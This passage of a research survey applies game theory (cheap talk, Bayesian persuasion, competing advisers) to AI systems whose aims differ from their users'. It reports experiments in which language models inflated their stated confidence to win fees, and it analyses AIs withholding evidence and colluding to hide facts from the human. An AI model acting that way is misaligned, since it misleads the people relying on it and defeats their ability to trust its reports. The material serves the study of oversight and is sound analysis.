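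Suppose both believe that a third of new drugs are good. The company's best trial passes all the good drugs and half of the bad ones. A drug that passes is then equally likely to be good or bad, so the regulator might as well approve it, and two thirds of all drugs reach the market. This plan depends heavily on the common prior. If the regulator believed that only 30% of drugs were good, a drug that passed would have just a 46% chance of being good, and the regulator would approve nothing.

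In the version without a prior, new drugs keep arriving, and both sides eventually learn the quality of each one. The company makes calibrated forecasts from past drugs and designs each trial as if its forecast were a shared prior, but leaves a safety margin. For instance, it could design the trial so that 40% of bad drugs pass instead of 50%. At most 60% of drugs would then win approval, but even the regulator who started at 30% would approve a drug that passed.

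The regulator needs no particular beliefs, but it must have low regret. When it looks back at every drug it approved after a given kind of trial and result, it should not find that rejecting them all would have been clearly better. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) explains how it can achieve this by acting on its own calibrated forecasts. The company must also base its trials on the quality of past drugs and ignore past approvals. Otherwise the regulator might reject good drugs now to get more informative trials later. Under these conditions, the company does nearly as well in the long run as if it had always used the best single trial design in hindsight, taking into account how the regulator would have responded to that design.

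Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, made this approach much more efficient. The number of possible forecasts grows exponentially with the number of states, so full calibration quickly becomes impractical. They show that forecasts only need to be right on average within each group of days on which they lead the principal to offer the same terms and expect the same response. With thirty states, ten possible sets of terms and ten responses, there are 100 groups instead of a billion or more. They also show how to build in a safety margin when the agent receives a fixed share of revenue, and when the principal is trying to persuade the agent about a question with two possible answers. In some other games, no choice of terms leaves a margin.

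A guarantee is therefore possible even when the agent's goals differ from the principal's, but the agent must pursue its own goals competently. An agent that ignores its own payoff and acts only to harm the principal can defeat any mechanism. So can an agent that secretly foresees outcomes, because it can have no regret and still use its foresight selectively against the principal. Collina and colleagues rule this out by assumption, and prove that in one simple contract setting no mechanism works without such an assumption. Camara and colleagues have a mechanism for a better-informed agent, but its guarantee allows a loss that may not shrink however long the two interact. This is a serious limitation if the agent is an AI that knows more than the human.

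The theorem protects the principal, the party that sets the terms. In the drug example that is the company, and under its best trial the regulator makes the right decision on two thirds of drugs, which is no better than rejecting every drug without a trial. Similarly, the theorem protects an AI's developer when the developer sets the terms and a doctor responds, so a hospital gets that protection only if it sets the terms for the AI. Even then, the theorem compares the hospital's result with that of the best fixed terms available, which could be much worse than having an AI that shares the hospital's goals.

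### Outcomes that both parties can see

All these results require both parties to see the outcomes, including those of options they turned down. Regulators rarely learn how good a rejected drug would have been. A doctor who prescribes one treatment sees whether the patient recovers, but not what would have happened under a different one.

The agreement results also assume honesty, as Collina and colleagues note in their later paper on competing AIs. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that language-model agents raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1 when their reward depended only on being selected.

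Track records can expose an AI that always exaggerates, but not one that withholds what it knows. Suppose an AI can tell which half of a doctor's patients have a 90% chance of recovery and which half have a 30% chance. If it gives every patient a 60% chance, it is perfectly calibrated. A doctor who cannot tell the two groups apart will agree with it, and neither party's records will show that anything is missing.

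The proof does not apply to value judgements. Suppose the doctor and the AI are discussing whether a drug that adds two months of life is worth the severe nausea it causes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the doctor rates the trade-off 0.4 and the AI rates it 0.8. No later event will show what the right rating was, so neither party has an error to reduce, which the proof requires.

The doctor and the AI could instead forecast something observable, such as the patient's own rating of the decision a month later. The theorem would then apply, but only once both had accepted that this rating was what mattered. If the AI forecasts survival while the doctor forecasts comfort, they can give forecasts of 80% and 40% indefinitely and both be calibrated.

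Another option is *peer prediction*, which *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) describes as a way to elicit honest reports without checking them against the truth. It rewards people according to how their reports compare with other people's. This may reveal what people think about the drug, but it cannot correct a prejudice they all share.

A disaster that can happen only once has an observable outcome, but there is no track record for checking calibration. If an engineer gives a dam a 1% chance of failing and an AI gives it 20%, neither a failure nor a century without one will show which of them was calibrated. The theorem also allows the parties to keep disagreeing on a share δ of days, which could include the day they discuss the dam.

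They could look at forecasts for other dams, but their disagreement may be about which dams are similar enough to count. A good record on ordinary questions is also weak evidence. If the AI had made 10,000 forecasts of 1%, including the one for this dam, the dam's failure would change the observed frequency by only 0.01 percentage points. The result about a single conversation covers a case like this, but only for two ideal reasoners who share a correct prior.

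## What one AI with different aims will still reveal

An AI whose aims differ from the user's may do better by withholding some of what it knows, and a good track record does not rule this out. A user who knows those aims can still learn something by working out what the AI would gain from each thing it might say. Economists have studied this problem in models with one informed adviser and one decision-maker. The user may learn everything or nothing, depending partly on whether the adviser is free to lie.

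### Advice that nobody can check

Suppose a patient's right dose of a drug is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, where 1 is the maximum dose. An AI knows the right dose, but the doctor does not. The doctor's loss is the square of the gap between the dose given and the right dose. The AI works for the drug's maker and aims for a dose 0.1 higher than the right one, so its loss is the square of the gap between the dose given and that higher target. The doctor knows the AI's aim but cannot check anything it says. Economists call such advice *cheap talk*.

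The AI cannot credibly state the exact dose. If the doctor believed it, the AI would gain by adding 0.1. If the doctor allowed for this by subtracting 0.1, the AI would add 0.2, and so on. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium the adviser, here the AI, reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identified mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof.

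With two intervals that meet at t, the doctor gives t/2 after hearing "below t" and (1 + t)/2 after hearing "above t". If the right dose is exactly t, the AI must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise it would misreport doses close to t. The AI wants the doctor to give t + 0.1 in that case, so t + 0.1 must be halfway between the doctor's two possible doses. Solving for t gives 0.3. The doctor then gives 0.15 or 0.65, and the dose the AI wants at the boundary is 0.4, which is halfway between them.

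The same reasoning shows that with a bias of b, each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. At a bias of 0.1, three intervals would add up to more than 1.2, which is longer than the whole range, so the AI can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". At a bias of 0.25 or more, even two intervals do not fit, and the AI can say nothing credible.

Without advice, the doctor would always give 0.5, with an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. The two-interval equilibrium reduces this to 0.031. But there is always another equilibrium in which the AI's messages are meaningless and the doctor ignores them. So 0.031 is the lowest error the doctor can get in equilibrium, and the doctor isn't guaranteed any improvement.

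The AI also does worse because it isn't believed. Its average loss is 0.041 in the two-interval equilibrium, but would be only 0.01 if it could prove that it was reporting the exact dose. The doctor might do better by letting the AI set the dose, since the squared error would then be at most 0.01, a third of what it is when the doctor asks for advice and decides alone. In this model, handing over the decision is better for the doctor than asking for advice at any bias below about 0.29.

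That comparison is useful only to a doctor who knows the bias is small. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a person who takes recommendations as sincere and averages them with a prior belief. An adviser that knows the weights can exaggerate its recommendation by just enough to bring the person to any target it chooses. It misses the target only when it is unsure whether the person will also consult another AI.

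### Language models playing the same game

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in the adviser's position. They told each model the true state, its bias and how the payoffs worked, then asked it for one short message to the person deciding. Some prompts told the model to maximise its own payoff, while others stressed honesty. The experiment and its later extensions used 39,569 model calls.

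The researchers scored how much the messages revealed on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means nothing and 1 means enough to place the state in the correct twentieth of the range. They left Llama-3.3-70B out of their averages because it broke the required format too often.

| Bias | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Reader's squared error in that equilibrium | Information revealed in that equilibrium | Information revealed by the models |
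|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

As the theory predicts, the models revealed less as the bias grew, but they always revealed far more than they would in equilibrium. They typically stated the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum, and the prompts that stressed honesty made almost no difference. A reader who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the equilibrium predicts, though not by this method.

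Some of the models could name a correct interval after the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium had. At every bias, GPT-5.5 did so at least 65% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash at least 84% of the time. Two other reasoning models, Kimi-K3 and Claude Sonnet 5, did so between 20% and 64% of the time, and the four models without extended reasoning never did. When the researchers gave a number of intervals that was too high for any equilibrium, Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored that number and named a true interval in 9% to 35% of messages, while the others almost never did.

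The experiment does not show that the models are honest, because it did not test what they would do when vagueness would benefit them. The "reader" was a statistical program fitted to each model's own messages, so it learned to correct for any regular exaggeration. Against such a reader, the adviser's loss is b² if it discloses everything and b² plus the reader's error if it sends intervals. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out, the equilibrium strategy would have made the models worse off.

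Adding the bias is also a selfish adviser's best strategy if it expects the reader to take its number at face value. A doctor who took the number at face value would have given every patient a dose that was too high by the full amount of the bias.

### Choosing the evidence in advance

An adviser may be able to commit itself before it learns the facts, for example by designing a test whose result the other party will see. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies this case with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, but must by law report its result fully and honestly.

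Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can do better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, but still has no better option.

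Like the regulator in the drug-trial example, the judge gains nothing from this, because acquitting everyone would also have been right in 70 cases out of 100.

The only restriction on the prosecutor is that the judge's belief after the investigation must on average equal the prior. Here the judge ends at 50% in 60% of cases and at 0% in the other 40%, which averages 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an adviser can produce any spread of beliefs that satisfies this condition. The prosecutor can therefore find the best investigation from a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief. The payoff is 0 below a belief of 50% and 1 from there on. The highest average payoff the prosecutor can get by mixing beliefs lies on a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0% to 1 at a belief of 50%. At the prior of 30%, that payoff is 0.6.

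Commitment can also work entirely in the human's favour. If the AI in the dose example had to commit to a reporting rule in advance, and the doctor could see that it followed the rule, it would choose to report the exact dose. The doctor gives the average of the doses that fit the message, so the AI's expected loss is always the doctor's expected loss plus b². The AI cannot change b², so it does best by making the doctor as accurate as possible, however large its bias. The result differs from the prosecutor example because the prosecutor gains from moving the judge just past a threshold, and the AI's payoff has no such threshold.

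An AI's developer could provide this kind of commitment by publishing a reporting rule and letting outsiders check that the AI follows it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that language models usually lack it, because they give advice after seeing the facts and nobody verifies how they turn facts into advice. A prosecutor who could say anything without penalty would call every defendant "guilty", so the judge would ignore the word.

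### A limit on what the human can gain

The prosecutor's case is the one-bit version of the model that Yachbes and Tardos use for their bound. In the general version, the state is a string of n bits. The human scores a point for each bit guessed correctly, and the AI scores a point for each bit the human guesses to be 1. Both know the prior, and the AI commits to a rule for sending messages. Let R₀ be the score the human would expect from the prior alone. If the AI uses the rule that is best for itself, the human's expected score is at most (n + R₀)/2.

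The proof starts by adding the two scores on a single bit. If the bit is 1, they total 2 when the human guesses 1 and 0 when the human guesses 0. If the bit is 0, they total 1 whatever the human guesses. Over all n bits, the combined expected score is therefore at most n plus the expected number of ones, so the higher the AI's expected score, the lower the maximum for the human's.

The next step shows that the AI can always get a fairly high score. It can draw a second string at random from the prior and show the human both strings without saying which is real. The human considers the two equally likely, so where they differ, guessing 0 and guessing 1 are equally good. The proof settles these ties in the AI's favour, so the human guesses 1 wherever either string has a 1. If a bit is 1 with probability p, the human guesses 1 with probability 2p − p². Summing this probability over the bits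 and subtracting the total from the combined limit gives the bound. Since R₀ is at least n/2, the human's score is at most 3/2 of R₀.

The human often gains much less than that. If the bits are independent, the AI can treat each one as the prosecutor treats a defendant, and its advice doesn't improve the human's score. The advice helps only when the bits are related in a way that stops the AI from misleading the human about all of them at once. Yachbes and Tardos give a six-bit example in which the human expects 3.1 correct guesses without advice and 3.9 with it, a ratio of about 1.26.

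The exact maximum is unknown, but no prior reaches 3/2. The bound allows that ratio only if R₀ is n/2, which means that every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the AI then said nothing, the human would do as well by guessing 1 every time as by guessing any other way. That would give the AI a perfect score and leave the human with R₀.

The human's expected score never falls below R₀, because a rational human can always ignore the advice. An AI that shared the human's goal would reveal the string, and the human would score n.

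### Persuading someone with a different prior

The calculations so far assume a common prior. Suppose instead that the judge thinks 20% of defendants are guilty, while the prosecutor still thinks 30% are, and each knows the other's view. If the prosecutor runs the same investigation as before, the judge is only 37% sure that an incriminated defendant is guilty, and so acquits everyone.

To persuade this judge, the prosecutor must choose an investigation that incriminates only a quarter of the innocent. Under the judge's prior, it incriminates 20 guilty and 20 innocent defendants out of 100, which is just enough to convict. The prosecutor expects it to incriminate 30 guilty defendants and a quarter of 70 innocent ones, for a conviction rate of 47.5%, while the judge expects a rate of 40%.

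If the prosecutor's prior is correct, the judge's mistaken prior makes the verdicts more accurate. Out of every 100 defendants, the judge convicts all 30 who are guilty and acquits 52.5 of the 70 who are innocent, and so is right in 82.5% of cases. A judge with the correct prior of 30% would be right in only 70%, because the prosecutor has to offer stronger evidence to convince a more sceptical judge.

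Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, considers a prosecutor who doesn't know the prior, only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. By the averaging condition, the prior could be as low as 20%, if each convicted defendant was equally likely to be guilty or innocent and everyone acquitted was innocent. It could be as high as 70%, if everyone convicted was guilty and each acquitted defendant was equally likely to be guilty or innocent. The investigation that incriminates a quarter of the innocent would persuade the judge at any prior in that range.

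*Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that the two parties' beliefs remain linked whatever the evidence. The prosecutor starts with odds of guilt of 3 to 7 and the judge with 1 to 4, so the prosecutor's odds are 12/7 times the judge's, and they stay in that ratio. When the judge reaches even odds, the prosecutor is at 12 to 7, or 63%.

Differing priors can make persuasion worthwhile where it would otherwise be useless. In an example from Alonso and Câmara, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work as hard as possible on a project, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the project's expected value. With a common prior, no pilot study could raise the effort that the politician expects, because the bureaucrat's estimate would on average stay the same. But suppose they disagree about the project's value as follows:

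| Value of the project | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% |

The bureaucrat expects 1.7 and the politician expects 1.1, so revealing the true value would probably reduce effort. The politician can instead commission a study that reveals only whether the value is 1.5. If it is, effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, effort rises to 1.83, because the bureaucrat then considers 2 five times as likely as 1. The politician is 90% sure the value is not 1.5, so expects effort to average 1.8.

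Alonso and Câmara consider an adviser with smooth preferences over a person's action, where that action equals the person's expectation. They prove that with at least three states, the adviser can gain from some study for almost every pair of priors, even if the adviser wants the person to do as badly as possible. A user therefore cannot infer that an AI has similar goals just because it volunteers evidence.

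A difference in beliefs can also be rewritten as a difference in goals. The prosecutor with a 30% prior chooses the same investigation as one who shares the judge's 20% prior but values convicting a guilty defendant at 1.5 and an innocent one at 0.875. These values are the ratios of the two priors for guilt (0.3/0.2) and for innocence (0.7/0.8). An observer who sees only the choice of investigation can't tell which kind of prosecutor made it.

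### The same goal and different beliefs

An AI that shares the user's goal can also have a reason to hide evidence. Garber and colleagues found that a shared goal gives the AI a reason to report truthfully, but they assumed a common prior. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who has the same goal as the decision maker but a different prior. The adviser may or may not find evidence, and can withhold it but not falsify it.

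Suppose a doctor's best guess for a dose is 50 mg and an AI's is 60 mg. Both want the patient to get the right dose. The AI may have a trial result, which each would consider exactly as reliable as their own guess, so each would average the two. If the result is 40 mg, the doctor would give 45 mg after seeing it, but the AI would think 50 mg is best. If the doctor gives 50 mg when the AI reports nothing, the AI would therefore withhold this result, and any other between 30 and 50 mg. It would disclose a result of 20 mg, because it would then think 40 mg is best, and the 35 mg the doctor would give after seeing the result is closer to that than 50 mg.

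A doctor who understands this gives less than 50 mg when the AI reports nothing, because the AI may be hiding a low result. This changes which results the AI withholds, but it still withholds some. Che and Kartik prove that an adviser discloses everything only if the adviser and the decision-maker would agree on the best action after seeing the evidence. In this example the doctor and the AI would always differ by 5 mg, and the AI withholds the same results as one that had the doctor's prior but wanted every patient to get 5 mg too much. More reliable evidence reduces the problem. If both gave the trial nine times the weight of their prior, they would differ by only 1 mg.

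The disagreement also helps by giving the AI more reason to look for evidence. The AI expects the doctor's dose to be 10 mg too low without a trial result and only 5 mg too low with one. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) gives a general version of this effect. Roughly, when two people have different priors, each expects better evidence to move the other's view closer to their own prior. An AI that shared the doctor's prior and merely preferred higher doses would not expect evidence to move the doctor toward the dose it prefers. Che and Kartik show that when finding evidence takes effort, a decision maker does better with an adviser who disagrees at least slightly than with one who has the same prior.

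### An AI that is paid to be trusted

In practice, people use the same AI repeatedly and can stop relying on one that misleads them. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can either do a task alone or pay an AI a fee to try it. The AI knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. It earns the fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know how capable the AI is, or whether it reports honestly or just tries to earn as many fees as possible. A user who does the task alone learns nothing about how the AI would have done.

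In the two-round version, honest reporting by a fee-seeking AI is never an equilibrium. If the user expected honesty, they would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. The AI could then claim high confidence on a hard task and collect the fee without damaging its reputation. When its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, the AI claims high confidence every time in equilibrium.

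Arghal and colleagues gave a language model the role of the fee-seeking AI. They told the model its true chance of success, so any misreport was a choice rather than a calibration error. They tested 100 combinations of the user's initial beliefs about the AI and how much the AI valued future fees. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete.

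A second experiment used real multiple-choice mathematics questions. The model had to judge its own chances of being right and could report any level of confidence. When the researchers simply asked, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points. In the game, the gap rose to 19 points. The reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, the model was 14 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 29 points when it was simply asked.

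Arghal and colleagues calculated from the first experiment that a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what an honest AI would have added. Knowing exactly how the model exaggerated would recover less than a third of this loss. The model sends the same "high confidence" for many hard tasks as for easy ones, so no correction can tell them apart, whereas in the dose game a reader could subtract the bias and find the truth.

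The model still bluffed less than the theory predicts. In the cases where the only equilibrium was to claim high confidence every time, it did so on 72% of hard tasks. It seems to have underestimated how much the user trusted it. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that the user would accept a confident report, when acceptance was certain. Even where its reputation was secure, it expected less than half of the next round's fee. Given these estimates, it almost always made the choice that would earn it the most. A model with more accurate estimates would therefore probably have bluffed more.

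## Several AIs with different aims

A person who cannot trust one AI can also ask another with different interests. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues prove that a group of AIs that meets a certain condition can serve a person almost as well as a single AI with exactly that person's goal, even if every AI in the group has aims of its own. This is the strongest general guarantee so far that does not need a shared goal.

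### Biases that cancel

The condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' utility functions comes close to the human's. With k AIs, there must be weights w₁ to w_k, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and state y

> | w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

where u is the human's utility and U₁ to U_k are the AIs'. The set of all weighted averages of some functions is their *convex hull*, so this is the convex-hull condition. Collina and colleagues call it market alignment. The constant c makes no difference to anyone's choices, and the human doesn't have to know the weights.

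Suppose a doctor can prescribe drug A, drug B or an older treatment. One of the two drugs would cure the patient with probability 90% and the other with probability 30%, and the doctor considers each equally likely to be the better one. The older treatment cures 70% of patients. Two AIs know which drug is better. AI A, built by the maker of drug A, wants the patient cured, but adds 0.5 to its utility if the doctor prescribes drug A and subtracts 0.5 if the doctor prescribes the rival's drug. AI B does the reverse. If drug A is the better one, the utilities are:

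| Treatment | Doctor | AI A | AI B | Average of the two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Drug B | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Older treatment | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Each AI prefers its maker's drug even when the other drug is better. But each company gains from a sale exactly what the other loses, so the biases cancel when the two AIs' utilities are averaged. The average equals the doctor's utility, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

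If the doctor could consult only AI A, that AI's best strategy would be to recommend drug A whenever it was the better drug and half the time when it wasn't. When recommended, drug A would then be the better drug with probability 2/3, so the doctor would do equally well choosing it or the older treatment. The doctor would average 0.75. If the doctor consults both AIs, the theorem guarantees 0.9 in every equilibrium.

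### The proof

The AIs all have the same evidence. Each AI first commits to a conversation rule, which specifies its reply at every point in any conversation. The human sees all the rules and then chooses the best way to question the AIs and act on their answers. For the proof of the main theorem, let C* be the rule that a perfectly aligned AI would use, and U* the utility the human would expect from it.

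1. Take any equilibrium, and suppose one AI switches to C*. The human could ignore the other AIs, so the human now gets at least U*.
2. Assume that the outcome after the switch is the same whichever AI makes it. This is true whenever C* tells the human the best action, because the human will take that action whoever recommends it.
3. In equilibrium, no AI gains by switching. Each AI's expected utility after the switch is therefore no higher than before.
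4. Multiply each AI's utility by its weight and add the results. The weighted sum after the switch is no higher than before. This step needs the assumption in step 2, since otherwise it would add up utilities from different outcomes.
5. The weighted sum is always within ε of the human's utility minus c. So it is at least U* − c − ε after the switch, and before the switch it is at most the human's equilibrium utility − c + ε.
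6. Combining these, the human's equilibrium utility is at least U* − 2ε.

In the example, suppose AI A uses the rule that would suit it best if it were alone, and AI B says nothing. AI A then expects 1.0 and AI B 0.5, which average to the doctor's 0.75. If either AI always named the better drug, both would expect 0.9. AI A would lose 0.1 but AI B would gain 0.4, so AI B will name the better drug. Whenever the doctor is doing worse than possible, telling the truth would raise the AIs' average, so at least one of them has a reason to do it.

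The AIs have to take each other into account. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. A prosecutor always prefers conviction and a defence lawyer always prefers acquittal, but both care more about their preferred verdict when it is correct. The judge's utility is the sum of theirs. If the prosecutor and the defence lawyer each plan as though the judge had no other adviser, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" about every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge is then right two thirds of the time, no better than if they convicted everyone.

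### A human who chooses with noise, or picks one AI

Step 2 of the proof can fail if the human learns only roughly how good each action is, because when two actions are almost equally good, a tiny difference in what the AIs say could change the choice. Collina and colleagues' second theorem avoids this by having the human choose with some noise. The human honestly reports a utility estimate for every action in each round, then picks an action with probability proportional to e^(λ × estimated utility). Small changes in the estimates then change these probabilities only slightly. With n actions, the noise reduces the human's expected utility by at most ln(n)/λ.

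This version also assumes that the human's and the AIs' evidence are substitutes in the strong sense that Frongillo and colleagues introduced, so agreement implies accurate estimates. With two actions, λ must be about 6.9 to keep the loss from noise to 0.1. Because the bound's constants are very large, keeping the main error term to 0.1 as well, with a 1% chance that the conversation fails to reach agreement, requires about 4 × 10²³ rounds. The theorem shows that exact knowledge of the best action isn't essential, but it gives no useful guarantee for a conversation of realistic length.

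The third theorem changes the game instead. The human tries out all the AIs, works out which one would give the highest expected utility, and then uses only that one, as a hospital might before signing a contract. If the human is getting less than U*, any AI that switches to C* will be chosen, and the human then talks only with C*, whichever AI switched. Step 2 therefore holds without any assumption about the evidence, and the human gets at least U* − 2ε.

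An AI's payoff in this game depends on what the human does, not on whether the AI is chosen. AI B offers the doctor better advice because otherwise the doctor will follow AI A's advice and prescribe too much of drug A. The theorem requires the chosen AI to behave the same way after the trial as during it.

### How well language models fit the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of imperfect AIs can match a person's judgements better than any single AI does. The first test used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. GPT-4.1-mini played the human, rating each scenario under one prompt, and also played 100 AIs, each using a reworded version of that prompt. The second test used film ratings from MovieLens. Real viewers' average ratings served as the human utility, and 100 differently prompted language models served as the AIs.

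The best combination with non-negative weights had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single AI's on ETHICS, and 75% lower on MovieLens. When the weights had to add up to 1, the reductions were 52% and 71%. On survey questions from OpinionQA, combinations of nine language models matched individual people's answers better than the best single model.

These figures are averages, whereas the theorem needs a close match for every action in every state. On MovieLens, the simple average of the AIs was also less accurate than the best single AI. The AIs must have had errors in common, because independent errors would mostly have cancelled. This counts against one argument that the condition will hold. Collina and colleagues show that if developers all aim at the user's utility and miss it independently, with errors that average out to zero, then a simple average of enough AIs will be close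 to it. With ten actions and 1,000 states, 645 AIs are enough for ε = 0.1 with 95% probability, and a million times as many states would require only about twice as many AIs.

The researchers also computed equilibria of small games in which the human picks one AI. The human's utility sometimes equalled the theoretical bound but never fell below it, even in the worst equilibrium. Adding a second AI gave a large improvement in most cases.

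One of their games shows how competition can work even when the condition fails. It has three situations, which we can take to be equally likely. In each, the human values an ideal action at 0.92 and a compromise at 0.78. All five AIs value the compromise at 0.70. Three of the AIs each value the ideal action at 0.95 in one situation. In all other cases, the AIs value it at 0.10. Suppose all five start by always recommending the compromise.

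| Next offer | Ideal action recommended in | Human's utility | Offering AI's utility, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 | its own situation | 0.83 | 0.70 → 0.78 |
| AI 2 | its own situation and AI 1's | 0.87 | 0.50 → 0.58 |
| AI 3 | all three situations | 0.92 | 0.30 → 0.38 |

No AI can then make the human a better offer, so the process stops and the human gets the ideal action every time. The human's utility in this game is far from the AIs' convex hull, with the smallest possible ε above 0.4, so the theorem guarantees the human only about 0.1. The convex-hull condition is therefore sufficient for a good outcome but not necessary.

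### Earlier theory of competing advisers

The economics paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies whether competition between interested advisers brings out the truth when they can withhold facts but can prove the ones they disclose. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows an adviser's interests may not need competition, because they will be suspicious if the adviser withholds something. Competition is not always enough for an unsophisticated decision-maker, but it can be if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. For example, if the maker of drug A can prove when drug A is better and its rival can prove when drug B is better, even an unsophisticated doctor will always learn which to prescribe.

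Competition can also help when nobody can prove anything and nobody commits to a rule. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that with two or more advisers and more than one thing to find out, full revelation is usually possible, however large the conflict of interest. Suppose a doctor must choose both the dose of a drug and the length of the course. One AI favors too high a dose but has no bias about the length, and the other favors too long a course but has no bias about the dose. The doctor can ask only the first AI about the length and only the second about the dose. If both AIs were biased about the dose, the doctor would have nobody to ask about it, even if one wanted it higher and the other lower. The result also shows only that an equilibrium with full revelation exists. In another equilibrium, the doctor ignores both AIs.

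*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) showed that competition between advisers can increase or decrease how much they reveal. It identified a condition on the signals available to each adviser that determines whether competition always reveals at least as much as collusion would. When this condition holds, the guarantee applies whatever the advisers want, but it may be weak, because advisers who all want to hide the same fact would reveal nothing about it if they colluded. The convex-hull condition adds a restriction on what the AIs want, but it guarantees the human's utility.

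Some laboratory evidence suggests that competition helps. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye compared one human sender with two who revealed information in turn, and found that the two revealed more in total.

### When all the AIs share a bias

In the drug example, neither AI was biased against the older treatment. Now suppose its patent has expired, so neither company profits from it. Both AIs will then prefer either drug to the older treatment, and averaging their utilities doesn't remove this shared bias.

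In a simpler case, 30% of patients need a drug and the rest do better with exercise. The right treatment is worth 1 to the doctor and the wrong one 0. Two companies sell equally good drugs, and the doctor divides prescriptions evenly between them. Each company's AI values the patient's health as the doctor does but, because of the even split, adds a bonus s whenever the doctor prescribes either drug. The average of the AIs' utilities has the same bonus, so the best choice of c leaves an error of s/2. The theorem therefore guarantees the doctor only 1 − s.

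If s is below 1, both AIs still prefer exercise for patients who need it, and the doctor learns the truth in every equilibrium. If s is above 1, both want every patient to take a drug, just as the prosecutor always wanted a conviction. In one equilibrium, one AI recommends drugs the way the prosecutor's investigation incriminated defendants, and the other says nothing. The doctor follows the recommendations but does no better than by prescribing exercise to everyone. Adding a hundred more AIs with the same bonus would not remove this equilibrium, since none of them would gain by revealing more.

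More AIs therefore help only if their biases differ. Competing companies' AIs could still share an interest in making people use AI more, or have similar faults because they learned from similar data. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Raghavan that competing generative models tend to produce similar content, although stronger competition can counteract this. Similar content is a reason not to assume that the models' errors are independent, though it does not prove that their aims are similar.

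### Agreements between the AIs

An equilibrium rules out only the gains an AI could make by changing its own rule alone. In the game with three situations, competition left three of the AIs with about 0.38 each and the other two with 0.10. If all five had kept recommending the compromise, each would have had 0.70, and the human would have had 0.78 instead of 0.92. Such an agreement would not hold by itself, because AI 1 could gain by breaking it, but the AIs might find a way to enforce it.

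When the convex-hull condition holds exactly, collusion is harder. Any outcome worse for the human than U* lowers the weighted sum of the AIs' utilities, so at least one AI must be worse off than if the AIs had told the truth. The others could try to compensate that AI, but in the example with drugs A and B, the weights are equal, so hiding the truth lowers the AIs' total utility and no payment between them could leave both better off.

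If the human's utility gives unequal weights to the AIs' utilities, a transfer between the AIs can let both gain from hiding a fact that the human is worse off not knowing. Suppose the human's utility is 0.9 times AI 1's plus 0.1 times AI 2's, and hiding the fact lowers AI 1's utility by 0.1 and raises AI 2's by 0.5. The human's utility then falls by 0.04. If AI 2 can transfer 0.2 units of utility to AI 1, AI 1 gains 0.1 overall and AI 2 gains 0.3.

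AIs that can read each other's code might not need payments, because each could be programmed to keep an agreement only with programs that will keep it too. Making AIs easier to inspect might therefore help them trust each other, as well as helping the human trust their rules. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) comes from a project on formally verifying collusion between transparent AI agents.

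### Many users, and facts that only one AI knows

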